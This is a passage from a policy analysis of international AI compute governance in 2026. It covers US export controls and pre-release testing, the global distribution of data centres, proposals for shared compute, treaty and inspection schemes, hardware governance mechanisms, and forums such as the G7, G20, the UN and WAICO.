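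The administration does accept a threshold based on capability. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. This measures danger more directly than a count of operations. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* notes that refinements after training that use little compute can change what a model is able to do without taking it over a compute threshold. But a capability test can only be run once there is a model to examine, whereas a developer can work out its compute before training starts. Canada and Japan also could not copy a secret threshold into their own laws, so it is a poor basis for a harmonised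 scheme.

The positions of the administration and of Heim and colleagues are closest on know-your-customer checks. Since November, BIS has expected chip suppliers to keep records of the checks that foreign data centres make on their customers. Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, indicated at Chapel Hill that he saw no reason to relax the limits on chips for China. The administration would accept checks on whether a customer is Chinese-owned, but would probably refuse checks on what an American customer is training. A provider would collect much of the same information for both, so a later administration could add the second check with little extra work.

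The US administration could similarly defend some registers more easily than others. BIS already knows from export licences and monthly reports where many advanced chips abroad have gone, and the administration could defend a fuller register of exported chips as a way to stop smuggling. A register of data centres inside the US would resemble the Biden reporting duty that Trump abolished. Sharing it through the G20 would also show China and Russia where America's largest AI sites are.

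Workload checks would meet the most resistance, at least if foreigners carried them out. In New Delhi, Kratsios promoted American AI exports partly by promising buyers that their sensitive data could stay within their borders and under their control. An outside inspector who reads a customer's code would break that promise. Kratsios also mentioned cryptographic protection of confidential data, which is close to the confidential computing that Heim and colleagues hope will make such checks possible. At home, the administration has gone further than a workload check by asking developers for access to the finished model.

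### US practice in 2026

The administration's conduct is the best test of whether a government can manage without new AI rules. In April 2026 the developer Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was unusually good at hacking. The June order followed, inviting developers to give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, and Anthropic had to withdraw both from the public until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. OpenAI released it broadly in July after the administration approved the launch, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.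 The centre argues that no single step created a licensing system but that together the steps amount to one.

In October, Adam Conner, who wrote that analysis, pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the administration had still not published its framework for this testing. Outsiders therefore did not know which models it covers, who may see it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The last point matters for the G7 because, if American developers are barred from showing an unreleased model to British or Japanese testers, those governments must rely on Washington's account of its dangers.

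The administration replies that the testing is voluntary. The order uses that word, and section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or pre-clearance of AI models. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* supports this reading, describing the order as largely an extension of testing agreements that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic already had with the Commerce Department. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* even treats the voluntary design as a possible weakness, because a major developer could decline to take part.

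The reply describes the order correctly but does not answer the complaint about the export controls, which the Commerce Department imposed under separate powers. Section 3(c) limits what officials can claim the order authorises and does not affect those powers. A developer that has just seen a competitor lose its two best products will find it hard to refuse a request. It is less certain that fear was OpenAI's reason, because Conner infers this mainly from the timing.

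These events only partly fit the position. The administration kept its promise not to create a new body, and relied on the NSA and the Commerce Department instead. But it did not leave the problem to sector regulators or wait for harm, since the NSA tests for what a model could do. Kratsios had also said that companies need regulatory certainty, and an unpublished framework gives them little. By late June the change had unsettled the industry so much that some people in it wanted Biden-style regulation back, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

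Opponents of licensing can also cite the government's treatment of Anthropic. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, accepts voluntary testing before release but warns that any regulatory "choke point" will become a tool of political power. That fear is reasonable, given that Anthropic was already fighting the Defense Department in court when the government acted. But no AI licensing law existed in June 2026. The government instead used export law, which had no written standard for when a model is too dangerous to release. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls this the worst version of a licensing regime, because it was arbitrary and came after the models were already in use. A published rule with a right of appeal would not remove the political danger, but it would let a company hold officials to a stated standard.

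The June controls also weakened the argument about being left behind. They cut off customers in allied European countries, who learned that Washington could take away an American model overnight. An article on Lawfare, a national security law site, argues that governments will respond by looking for alternatives, the most available of which are Chinese or open-source. Huang's advice to build data centres at home would not have helped those customers, because they could not run Anthropic's models themselves.

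### Replies from Britain, Canada and the EU

Britain's science and technology minister, Chris McDonald, did not dispute the opportunity the executives described. He told the news agency AFP that people who lead businesses "have a different set of responsibilities to people running countries". He said Britain wanted both faster adoption and public trust, and that governments had to win local communities' support when building data centres. He differed in emphasis, since Kratsios also says that adoption depends on trust, and McDonald did not ask for a new body or a compute rule.

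Outlook Business' *US Pushes G20 To Hold Back On New AI Regulation* reported that Canadian officials would probably argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. Canada then endorsed the Carolina Principles along with everyone else.

The EU gave the fullest answer. In Chapel Hill, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, played down the gap with Washington. Digital Journal's *Europe, US closer than they look on tech rules, says EU tech chief* (2026) reports her argument that American courts end up doing much of the policing that European regulators do. Stan (2026), in *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*, adds that she saw state laws leading to the same protections. The comparison with courts is of limited use for compute oversight, because a court can award damages after an accident but will not tell a government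 that someone is about to train a very large model. State laws are a closer match, but the administration is trying to remove them.

Virkkunen also said that attacks by rogue AI models required governments to work together, but admitted that so many countries would not easily agree. By the end of the month, she had told a conference in Brussels that the US openly said it did not want international regulation, but that the EU would keep seeking agreements on AI safety and security, as mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն Թրամփին. Մենք կշարունակենք պնդել գլոբալ արհեստական ինտելեկտի անվտանգության կանոնների վրա* (2026) reports. In response to the economic argument, she said that well-designed rules help innovation because people need to trust a technology. She also said that talks were already under way in forums such as the G7, where any agreement would still need American consent.

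## The case for access to compute and national control first

Huang advised every country to build AI infrastructure. Most countries have very little of it, and some researchers and campaigners argue that the G20 should address this shortage before it turns to oversight. They worry that oversight designed by the few states with large data centres would entrench the imbalance. Those states would decide what counts as a risk and who gets chips, and other countries would have to follow rules they had not helped write.

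Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins point out in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that a government can most easily enforce rules on data centres in its own territory. It could, for example, require an audit of a developer's data and algorithms before training starts. A government without data centres in its territory has nothing to inspect, so compute oversight gives the most power to states that already have compute.

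### Where the compute is

According to the ITU, only 32 countries host data centres with the computing power for advanced AI development, and more than 150 have none. The figure comes from University of Oxford researchers, who counted something slightly different.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues conducted their first census in October 2023, listing the cloud regions of six large compute providers: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. A cloud region is a group of linked data centres near a particular city, and customers choose one when they rent compute. The researchers checked the providers' websites and customer interfaces to see which Nvidia AI chips each region offered. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of these, in 30 countries, had AI chips. Seventeen of those 30 countries had chips suited to training (the A100 from 2020 or the H100 from 2023). The other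 13 had only the V100 from 2017, which is better suited to running finished models.

The same divide exists within the G20, where eleven of the 19 member countries, including the whole G7, had training chips in that census. Argentina, Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey had only the V100, and Russia had nothing from these providers. The AI diffusion rule later put the seven V100 countries and India in its middle tier, so the US planned to cap chip purchases by G20 members that were already short of compute.

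The Oxford team updated the census in 2025 and added three European providers. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that it found 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries, one more country than the ITU counted. Only 24 of the 33 had chips for training, so the ITU's figure of 32 is too high for "advanced AI development". Brazil was the only country in South America with any AI chips, and South Africa was the only one in Africa. The 2023 census had also found V100s in Argentina, Chile and Peru, but by 2025 the providers had probably withdrawn them or the researchers had stopped counting them.

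Both censuses leave out private clusters such as Meta's, government supercomputers and smaller local providers. The 2023 count showed no AI chips in Finland, although the country's LUMI supercomputer has 11,912. More seriously, both censuses count a region with a few hundred chips the same as one with a hundred thousand. The OECD now runs an automated version that covers more types of chip, but it still doesn't show how many chips each region has, because providers do not disclose their numbers.

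Electrical capacity is a better guide to the quantity of compute than the number of regions, and it shows far more concentration. The US had 26 of the 132 regions in the 2025 census (about 20%), one fewer than the EU, but it had 9.2 of the 13.8 gigawatts (67%) of AI data-centre capacity that *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) identifies for 2024. If companies carry out their published plans, the American share will reach 73% by 2030, with China at 5% and Britain at 3%. The Chinese figure is probably too low, since China discloses little about what it builds. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) measured performance instead, and put the US at about 75% and China at about 15% in March 2025.

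A country also has less control over the data centres on its soil than their location suggests. American companies run 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*. A 2018 US law lets American police demand data from American companies wherever the data centre is. A government that hosts an Amazon data centre can regulate it, but the US government can also do so to some extent.

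Access to compute and national control over it are separate goals, since a country's developers can rent compute abroad without their government having any control over it. Developers can send training jobs to the US with little loss of performance, which helps explain why the biggest clusters stayed there. African companies and researchers have mostly had to rent compute in Europe or the US, according to *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026), partly because daily blackouts in much of West and Central Africa deter the large providers.

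### IT for Change's brief to the G20

In 2024 IT for Change, an Indian non-profit that works on technology and social justice, proposed a G20 agreement on compute in a brief for T20 Brasil, the network of think tanks that advised the G20 during Brazil's presidency. IT for Change argues that a few people and governments decide how AI develops, while the job losses and environmental damage affect everyone. In poorer countries, public money for compute comes out of health and education, but countries that don't invest may fall far behind.

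In the first of the agreement's three commitments, governments would open up access to compute. They would use competition policy against concentration in the chip and cloud markets, pay for open-source compute software and encourage open protocols for cloud services. They would also plan shared regional facilities, since many countries cannot afford their own.

Governments would also agree not to use remote controls on hardware without consensus. Researchers and politicians had been discussing chips that a government could monitor or shut down remotely. IT for Change objects that foreign governments could use such chips to spy on or disable a country's AI systems. It expects that countries would respond by building separate, needlessly expensive systems, and that states would gain too much power over individuals' computing. It makes an exception for narrow dangers such as autonomous weapons,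 where countries might agree to such controls and trust each other more as a result.

The last commitment concerns the environment. The G20 would commission a global study of the effects of chip production and data centres, develop a system to compensate affected communities and countries, and work out limits on energy and water use for very large sites.

IT for Change does not discuss compute thresholds or identity checks in the brief. How its demands bear on the four oversight tools is a matter of inference:

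| Tool | Open access to compute | No remote control of hardware without consensus | Environmental study and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Fits: the duty follows the developer to any provider | Fits: developers do the count themselves | Fits: operations are a rough guide to energy use |
| Know-your-customer check | Partly conflicts: with more providers, a customer can split a run more easily | Fits, if the records stay with the provider's own government | No bearing |
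| Registers | Fits for large shared sites, but many small sites are harder to track | Fits for paper records; conflicts if chips report their own location abroad | Fits closely: both need each site's location and power use |
| Workload check | Partly conflicts: a provider sees only its own part of a split run | Conflicts if a foreign government reads the chips' counters; fits if the provider uses its own records | Fits a little: both use data on power draw |

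Most compute oversight is compatible with these demands. Heim and colleagues propose that compute providers do the monitoring, which requires no foreign access to the chips. Confidential computing is a borderline case. It gives outsiders no control of the chip, but a government that fears a hidden off switch would have to trust the American company that designed the chip.

The conflict over open access is less obvious but may matter more. Heim and colleagues rely on the small number of large providers to stop developers from hiding a run by splitting it among them, while IT for Change wants more providers and easier movement between them. If that happened, providers would have to share much more information about their customers to detect split runs.

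The environmental demand could help an overseer. On the earlier assumptions, a run of 10^26 operations at the 20-megawatt site takes 207 days and uses about 100 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A government that meters large data centres for environmental reasons can therefore estimate the most computation each could have done. It could collect the electricity data without first persuading anyone that AI is dangerous.

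The brief is weaker on the risks of AI itself. IT for Change acknowledges that easier access to compute could help people build harmful systems, but replies that concentrated supply has not prevented harm either. It would deal with autonomous weapons in a separate agreement. This approach leaves out general-purpose models that turn out to be good at hacking, the kind the US government restricted in June 2026. The demand about remote hardware also has a practical flaw, because a G20 ban would need the consent of the US, whose companies design most of the chips and whose government could require such controls through export law alone.

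### Plans for shared compute

Fabro Steibel of ITS Rio, a Brazilian research institute, has proposed a "Gavi for AI". Gavi is an alliance that has bought vaccines for poorer countries since 2000. Steibel described its method at a panel on which Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025) reports. Countries and foundations pool their money to buy something in short supply, and three groups share the work:

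1. One group raises the money and accounts for it.
2. Another decides what to buy, in technical terms.
3. A third decides how to distribute it.

Steibel said Gavi now buys more than a third of the vaccines purchased worldwide each year. Brazil, by comparison, has about 1% of the world's data centres and 0.2% of its computing power. Alisson O'Beirne, a Canadian official, agreed that countries bargain better together, and announced $10 million from Canada's development research agency for an "equal compute network" with Britain. Jason Slater of UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, offered its 140-member alliance on AI in manufacturing as a place to start.

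Ivy Lau-Schindewolf of OpenAI raised the main difficulty, which is that rich countries are short of compute too. A buyers' alliance would compete for chips with Microsoft and Google, which can outspend it. Chips are also harder to share than vaccines because they need a building, a steady power supply and skilled staff, and they age quickly. Nvidia's best chip in 2017, the V100, was no longer suited to training large models six years later. The alliance would also need American export licences for many destinations, so its members would still depend on Washington.

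The UN has a similar plan that would involve more money. In 2024 its members asked for ways to finance AI capacity in developing countries, and Secretary-General António Guterres responded in 2025 with voluntary options. In New Delhi in February 2026, he called for a $3 billion global fund to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power (UN News, 2026). The four largest US AI companies planned to spend that much on infrastructure about every day and a half in 2026.

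A $3 billion fund would still buy a useful amount of compute. Microsoft paid about $10 billion for 462,000 Nvidia chips, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* (2024). At that price, the fund could buy nearly 140,000 chips if it spent nothing on buildings, electricity or training people. If 150 countries shared them equally, each would get fewer than 1,000. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 chips would take about 290 days to reach even the EU's threshold. A government could therefore support both compute for poorer countries on this scale and strict oversight of the largest training runs without contradicting itself.

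Richer countries outside the US and China want control over compute as well as access to it. In September 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France invited India, Brazil, Canada and the Gulf states to pool their computing power and investment, GZERO Media reports. The same article cites an estimate that sovereignty in cloud computing and AI would cost Europe close to $600 billion over ten years. American companies sell "sovereign" AI services to governments that want more control, but Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these services often change a country's dependence without ending it.

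### What the New Delhi summit agreed

The AI Impact Summit of February 2026 was the best opportunity so far to turn such plans into commitments. India hosted it and had a working group on "democratizing AI resources". The India AI Impact Summit Secretariat's preparatory note (2025) listed compute first among those resources, ahead of data, models and skilled people.

The final declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), does not contain the word "compute". The signatories recognise the importance of affordable access to "AI resources" and "take note" of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which they call voluntary and non-binding. Diplomats use "take note" to acknowledge a document without committing to it, so the Carnegie Endowment goes too far when it calls the charter a collective commitment that the declaration adopted. The signatories promise no chips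 or money and set no limit on remote control of hardware.

Ninety countries, including the US, China and Russia, endorsed the text, as did the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Argentina, South Africa and Turkey are the only G20 countries that did not. Wide support was easy to win because the text is not binding.

India also promoted MAITRI, a proposed platform through which countries would share access to AI resources, though the declaration doesn't mention it. India's own programme, which is more concrete, aims to provide more than 38,000 AI chips as public infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026). That is almost three times as many as the 20-megawatt site in the earlier example would hold.

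### Access in exchange for oversight

Supporters of oversight can reply that the two aims belong in one bargain. States with chips would help others obtain compute, and the recipients would apply common rules to the resulting data centres. Sharing requires some rules in any case, because whoever runs a common facility has to decide who may use it and for what, and needs much the same information as a know-your-customer check provides. According to Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution* (2026), Bella Wilkinson of Chatham House, a British think tank, told a panel in New Delhi that countries which pool compute must also consider aligning their rules to some degree.

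Good regulation might also attract data centres. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) models trade in compute among 85 countries. Hardware makes up most of the cost of producing compute and has a world price, so the total cost differs by only 12–20% between countries. Modest problems with regulation, finance or trust can therefore cancel the advantage of cheap electricity, and Lokshin concludes that credible institutions matter more than power prices. But Lokshin's examples of what such institutions provide are enforceable data rules, stable regulation and reliable power contracts, and a duty to report training runs might add little to those.

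Critics answer that a bargain is coercive when one side controls the supply of chips. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* warns that a country dependent on the US or China for AI may face coercion. It gives the example of the US using its dominance in technology to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain. Most African and Latin American governments have less to bargain with than Britain does.

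Whether a deal is coercive depends largely on what happens to a country that refuses. A country that turns down compute from a fund is no worse off if it could never have bought that compute. But if a government restricts chips that a country could already buy, then offers to lift the restriction in return for new laws, a country that refuses is worse off than before. The diffusion rule did this to most of its middle tier, and the club approach would do the same. An exporter may reasonably put conditions on a dangerous product, but they are hard to defend if the exporter does not accept them itself. The US, for example, would be asking Brazil to adopt a reporting duty that the US has dropped at home.

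The criticism that compute governance locks in the imbalance therefore applies mainly to withholding chips. A threshold of 10^26 operations doesn't take compute from anyone, and for now it burdens mostly American developers. It could become a barrier later if countries that are behind today reach the threshold without having had a say in the duties attached to it.

Giving the weaker side an alternative could make the bargain fairer. The Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes that countries pool just enough compute to make their dependence reversible, so that they can walk away from bad terms. This at least partly supports putting access first, because a government with some compute to fall back on can negotiate more freely over oversight. But the pool's chips would still have to come from the same exporters.

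A bargain that trades oversight for chips or money is close to hypothetical for most countries without AI data centres, because they would be promising to oversee training runs that nobody can carry out there. It matters much more to Brazil, India and Indonesia, which have some data centres and want more. All three belong to the G20, where they can refuse to agree to a text on oversight until it also includes specific terms on chips or money.

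## The case for a treaty or a universal body instead

If the G20 agreed such terms, with chips for some members and oversight duties for all, nobody would have the authority to enter a data centre and check whether a government was complying. Some researchers conclude that these forums are the wrong place to govern compute and that a treaty with inspectors is needed. Others object mainly that the forums include too few states.

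The G7 leaves out China, which has more AI compute than any country except the US. The G20 includes China, but only 19 countries have their own seats. Singapore, Malaysia, Norway and the United Arab Emirates do not, and neither does Taiwan. For now, few of the excluded states could host a very large training run. Their exclusion therefore matters less for how much compute the rules would cover today than for whether the rules are seen as legitimate and whether developers could later move to these states to avoid them.

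The lack of inspectors is a bigger problem, at least if the rules are meant to limit compute. A country loses little by reporting its training runs while others don't. But a government that caps its developers' runs while a rival trains in secret could fall behind in a technology with military uses. It will want proof that the rival is complying, and neither the G7 nor the G20 has inspectors to provide it.

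### Belfield's four institutions

A 2023 survey that Natorski cites had already mapped 47 proposals for international AI institutions. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, works out one of the more detailed versions. The models are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports to states that do not accept those inspections. Belfield proposes four linked institutions:

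1. **National regulators.** A developer notifies its government before any training run above about 10^26 operations, and might later need approval. Auditors receive usage reports from the largest data centres and may eventually inspect them. The regulator can halt a run that breaks the rules and stop the company from building up a large stock of chips.
2. **An International AI Agency.** It writes common standards and checks that states and companies follow them. It begins by comparing published documents with the rules, then adds remote checks and finally visits to data centres. It also helps countries to gain skills and compute.
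3. **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Its members refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that has not met the agency's standards. A state that breaks the rules loses its supply until it complies again.
4. **A joint AI project.** The US, its allies and private companies carry out the largest training runs together at heavily guarded sites. The project starts as a pilot and gradually absorbs its competitors.

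The agency would differ from the certification body that Trager and colleagues propose, because it would monitor companies and data centres as well as governments. Belfield regards this as a difference of degree.

Losing access to chips would hurt a state because chips age quickly and it could not rely on a stockpile for long. A basic chip register would need reports from only six companies: Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The export ban would need the active support of only the US, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. But most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so it would probably need a special status to join, as it has in APEC.

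Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of US allies without China, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to the chip controls and fears of espionage. Such an agency would give the G7 countries and their allies the inspectors they lack. The inspectors could assure Japan that an American developer was following the rules, but could not tell Japan or the United States what was happening in a Chinese data centre. That removes much of the reason for preferring a treaty to the G7, at least until a later agreement brings China in.

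When Belfield wrote in September 2024, federal rules still required American developers to report large training runs, and Belfield expected the chip controls to continue with support from both parties. The US, the exporter on which the plan most depends, has since dropped the reporting requirement and begun to consider licences for some advanced chips bound for China, so it is now further from the plan.

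### The Pause Button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that could stop training above a set amount of compute. Belfield would let a very large run go ahead if it passed its checks, whereas the Pause Button is meant to make such a run technically impossible. It would rely on control over the few places where companies make advanced chips.

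Some of the controls would be built into the hardware. A chip could stop after a fixed number of operations, or need a licence that expires unless an authority renews it. It could also be made to exchange data at high speed only with approved chips. A global register would track each chip from factory to owner, sellers would check their customers, and governments would limit exports and perhaps production. Auditors would check supply records and usage logs against the rules.

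If the hardware failed to block a forbidden run, regulators could seize the chips or fine the data centre. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this with income tax, which employers withhold in advance and auditors check afterwards. But a government has to be willing to impose these penalties. If the government itself was behind the run, the sanction left to other states would be to stop selling it chips, much as in Belfield's plan.

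The cap is hard to design because a chip's operation count does not show whether the chip was used in a forbidden run. At the 14,000-chip site in the earlier example, each chip does about 7 × 10^20 operations in a run of 10^25, as many as it would do in three weeks of ordinary work. The cap therefore has to be combined with the licences or the limits on connections.

Al Ramiah and colleagues also want an expert panel to revise the threshold as algorithms improve. That is sensible, but governments would have to sign a treaty whose limits could tighten after they had joined. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that the political will and some of the technology do not exist yet.

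### What the hardware can do now

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms from the published research by how much of the technology exists. Some appear at more than one level because a simple version is ready but a secure one is not.

| Readiness | Main mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Providers' billing records; recognising training jobs when customers cooperate; rough power monitoring; trade data; physical inspections; refusing service to a customer; export controls; licensing based on developers' own reports |
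| Needs engineering but no basic research | Know-your-customer checks across providers; chip registers; software that verifies a chip's location; recognising disguised training jobs |
| Needs research and development | Secure counting of operations on the chip; cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model; off-switches; licences that the hardware enforces |
| Speculative | Runs that start only when several governments approve them cryptographically; limits on connections built into chips |

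The tools a treaty most needs are mostly in the lower half of the table. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, for example, but its counters are designed for finding faults, and an owner could interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If work had begun when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026, they would reach wide use between late 2031 and 2034. By then other countries may make competitive chips, which would leave exporters with less leverage to require the mechanisms.

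Physical inspection, the main exception, is ready now, but it takes many people and cannot run continuously. The 14,000-chip site could finish a run of 10^25 operations in 21 days, so an inspector who came every three months could miss four such runs unless the site's records revealed them.

Location checks are further along than most other chip-based tools. A trusted server sends a chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

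Ansari argues that hardware controls do not have to be unbreakable. A government with a specialised laboratory could alter individual chips but would struggle to alter thousands, and inspectors could check a sample for signs of tampering. A hidden flaw added at the factory would be much more serious because it would affect every chip in a production run. IT for Change's objection to remote control of chips would also apply to off-switches.

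A treaty signed today could require governments to declare large data centres, meter their electricity and admit inspectors. That should be enough to find most large sites and estimate the most computation each could have done, but not to prove what a particular training run produced. A limit on the size of data centres would therefore be much easier to verify than a limit on training runs. But a size limit would become less effective if developers learned to train the largest models across many small sites. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) over ordinary internet connections between continents, though these are far smaller than the leading models.

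### A forum for every state

Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, argue for the UN because they put wide membership first, whereas supporters of a treaty might accept a small membership to get inspections. They accept that the G7 can move faster on technical standards, but object that 118 countries have no part in the existing international initiatives on AI. They want governments to negotiate a "roadmap" at the UN, with annexes on subjects including testing advanced models and shared access to compute.

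The UN now has a forum open to all member states, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), it meets for up to two days a year to discuss cooperation and share experience. It may not deal with military AI, which is one of the main reasons rivals would want to verify each other's compute. The resolution mentions high-performance computing only as something developing countries need help to build.

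Delegations from 163 countries attended the first session of the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the US took part only at working level. In the consultations beforehand, governments ranked building capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

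Compute came up mostly as something to share. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* outlines the co-chairs' summary, which lists computing power among the divides between countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* notes calls for more investment in computing power. Secretary-General Guterres asked that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030, a demand about compute that does not affect which models developers train. None of the four areas of agreement in the co-chairs' summary concerns thresholds, customer checks or inspections.

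The next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a somewhat stronger mandate. Its co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must consult governments to reach "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI. A reporting threshold could in principle be one of them, though the result would only feed into further talks. The General Assembly has not yet decided whether the Dialogue will continue after that.

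China has meanwhile founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that eight more countries soon joined, and that in August the members were still settling WAICO's leadership and governance. WAICO is independent of the UN and was far from universal at that point, with fewer than a fifth as many members as the UN.

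WAICO has not taken up compute oversight either, at least in its published aims. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by RCC, a regional communications body to which six of the founders belong, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. Tanner and colleagues report that China's planning agency released an action plan for AI cooperation, which covers "intelligent computing", at the conference that followed the signing. The plan and WAICO's functions both fit China's offer to help other countries develop AI, which may appeal to governments that the US has made wait for chips. Brazil and Indonesia joined WAICO in July, and in November the US added both to the countries that need licences for advanced chips.

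### Whether soft law hardens

Supporters of the G7 and G20 can reply that a treaty would take too long and that voluntary rules can come first. The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a binding treaty on human rights that needs no inspectors in data centres, but the EU signed it in September 2024 and ratified it only in May 2026. The Dutch government's treaty database lists no ratification by Canada or Japan.

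The closest precedent for starting with soft law is the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls, which Al Ramiah and colleagues also name as a model. Thirty-three states launched it in 1996 to replace a Cold War committee that had kept strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. It has had 42 members since India joined in 2017, and they agree by consensus on a list of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses. The arrangement is not a treaty. It has a small secretariat in Vienna but no inspectors, and each government decides which exports to license.

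After thirty years, the arrangement still has no penalties, and a member may sell what another has refused to sell, though for some goods it is expected to tell the others. But the EU copies the arrangement's list into a regulation that binds exporters in every member state, and the US puts most of it into its own export rules. German and American exporters can go to prison for breaking these rules, even though the arrangement did not legally oblige any government to adopt the list.

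This process can be slow and uneven. In 2013 the members added certain hacking tools to the list. The EU adopted the change about a year later, but the US dropped its first draft after security researchers objected and did not bring a revised version into force until 2022. Russia is a member and can block new entries. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the US and several allies have introduced controls on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment outside the arrangement. The US also introduced its controls on AI chips outside it.

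The IAEA gained stronger powers over time. Belfield recounts that its first safeguards covered only research and small power reactors, and that its model agreement on inspections dates from the early 1970s. But the IAEA had a binding statute from the start, so it is a precedent for a treaty body gaining powers, not for a voluntary forum becoming a treaty body.

Wassenaar's record supports a limited version of the reply for compute. A G7 threshold could become binding if each member wrote it into law, and the EU and three US states already have laws it would fit into. In the G20, where Russia and China both have to agree, later updates could stall as they have in Wassenaar. Neither route would provide inspectors, so such soft law could spread a duty to report training runs but could not verify compliance with a limit on them.

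## What the G7's existing AI agreements could carry

Much of the disagreement between the four views is about facts. Could the existing G7 and G20 agreements include rules on compute, or would governments need a treaty or a new body? Do the members of the regional bodies have enough compute to be worth overseeing? Do governments keep the commitments they make in such forums? And can money persuade states to take part when they would otherwise stay out?

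The Hiroshima AI Process is the obvious place for the G7 to add compute rules. Under this voluntary scheme, companies publish reports on how they manage the risks of advanced AI, and several of the largest compute providers have taken part. But the reporting form has no question about compute, and adding one would provide only a small part of what oversight requires.

### The Hiroshima AI Process

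G7 leaders launched the process at their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023. That October they agreed on guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The principles contain 11 points, and the code turns them into 11 actions. The following list condenses the version in 総務省's *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide from Japan's communications ministry. A developer should:

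1. identify, assess and reduce risks throughout development, including before release
2. find and fix weaknesses and misuse after release
3. publish what its systems can and cannot do
4. share information and report incidents
5. adopt and publish policies for managing risk
6. invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders
7. help users to recognise AI-generated content, for example through watermarks
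8. give priority to research on safety
9. give priority to AI that addresses problems such as climate change and disease
10. support international technical standards
11. control the data it uses, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

None of the 11 actions in the G7's code of conduct mentions compute. Large training runs could fall under action 1, which starts to apply before a model is released, and the security of data centres could fall under action 6. But the code is for developers, so a company that only rents out chips has no role in it. Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent out chips but also develop models, so the code covers them as developers.

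At first the G7 could not tell who was following the code. In March 2024 its ministers asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, for a way to monitor compliance. According to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the advocacy group CAIDP, 20 organisations in ten countries tested a draft that summer. The OECD opened the Hiroshima reporting framework, which has 39 open-ended questions, on 7 February 2025. Only organisations from OECD members, members of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) and other states that have adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI may take part, which excludes Chinese developers.

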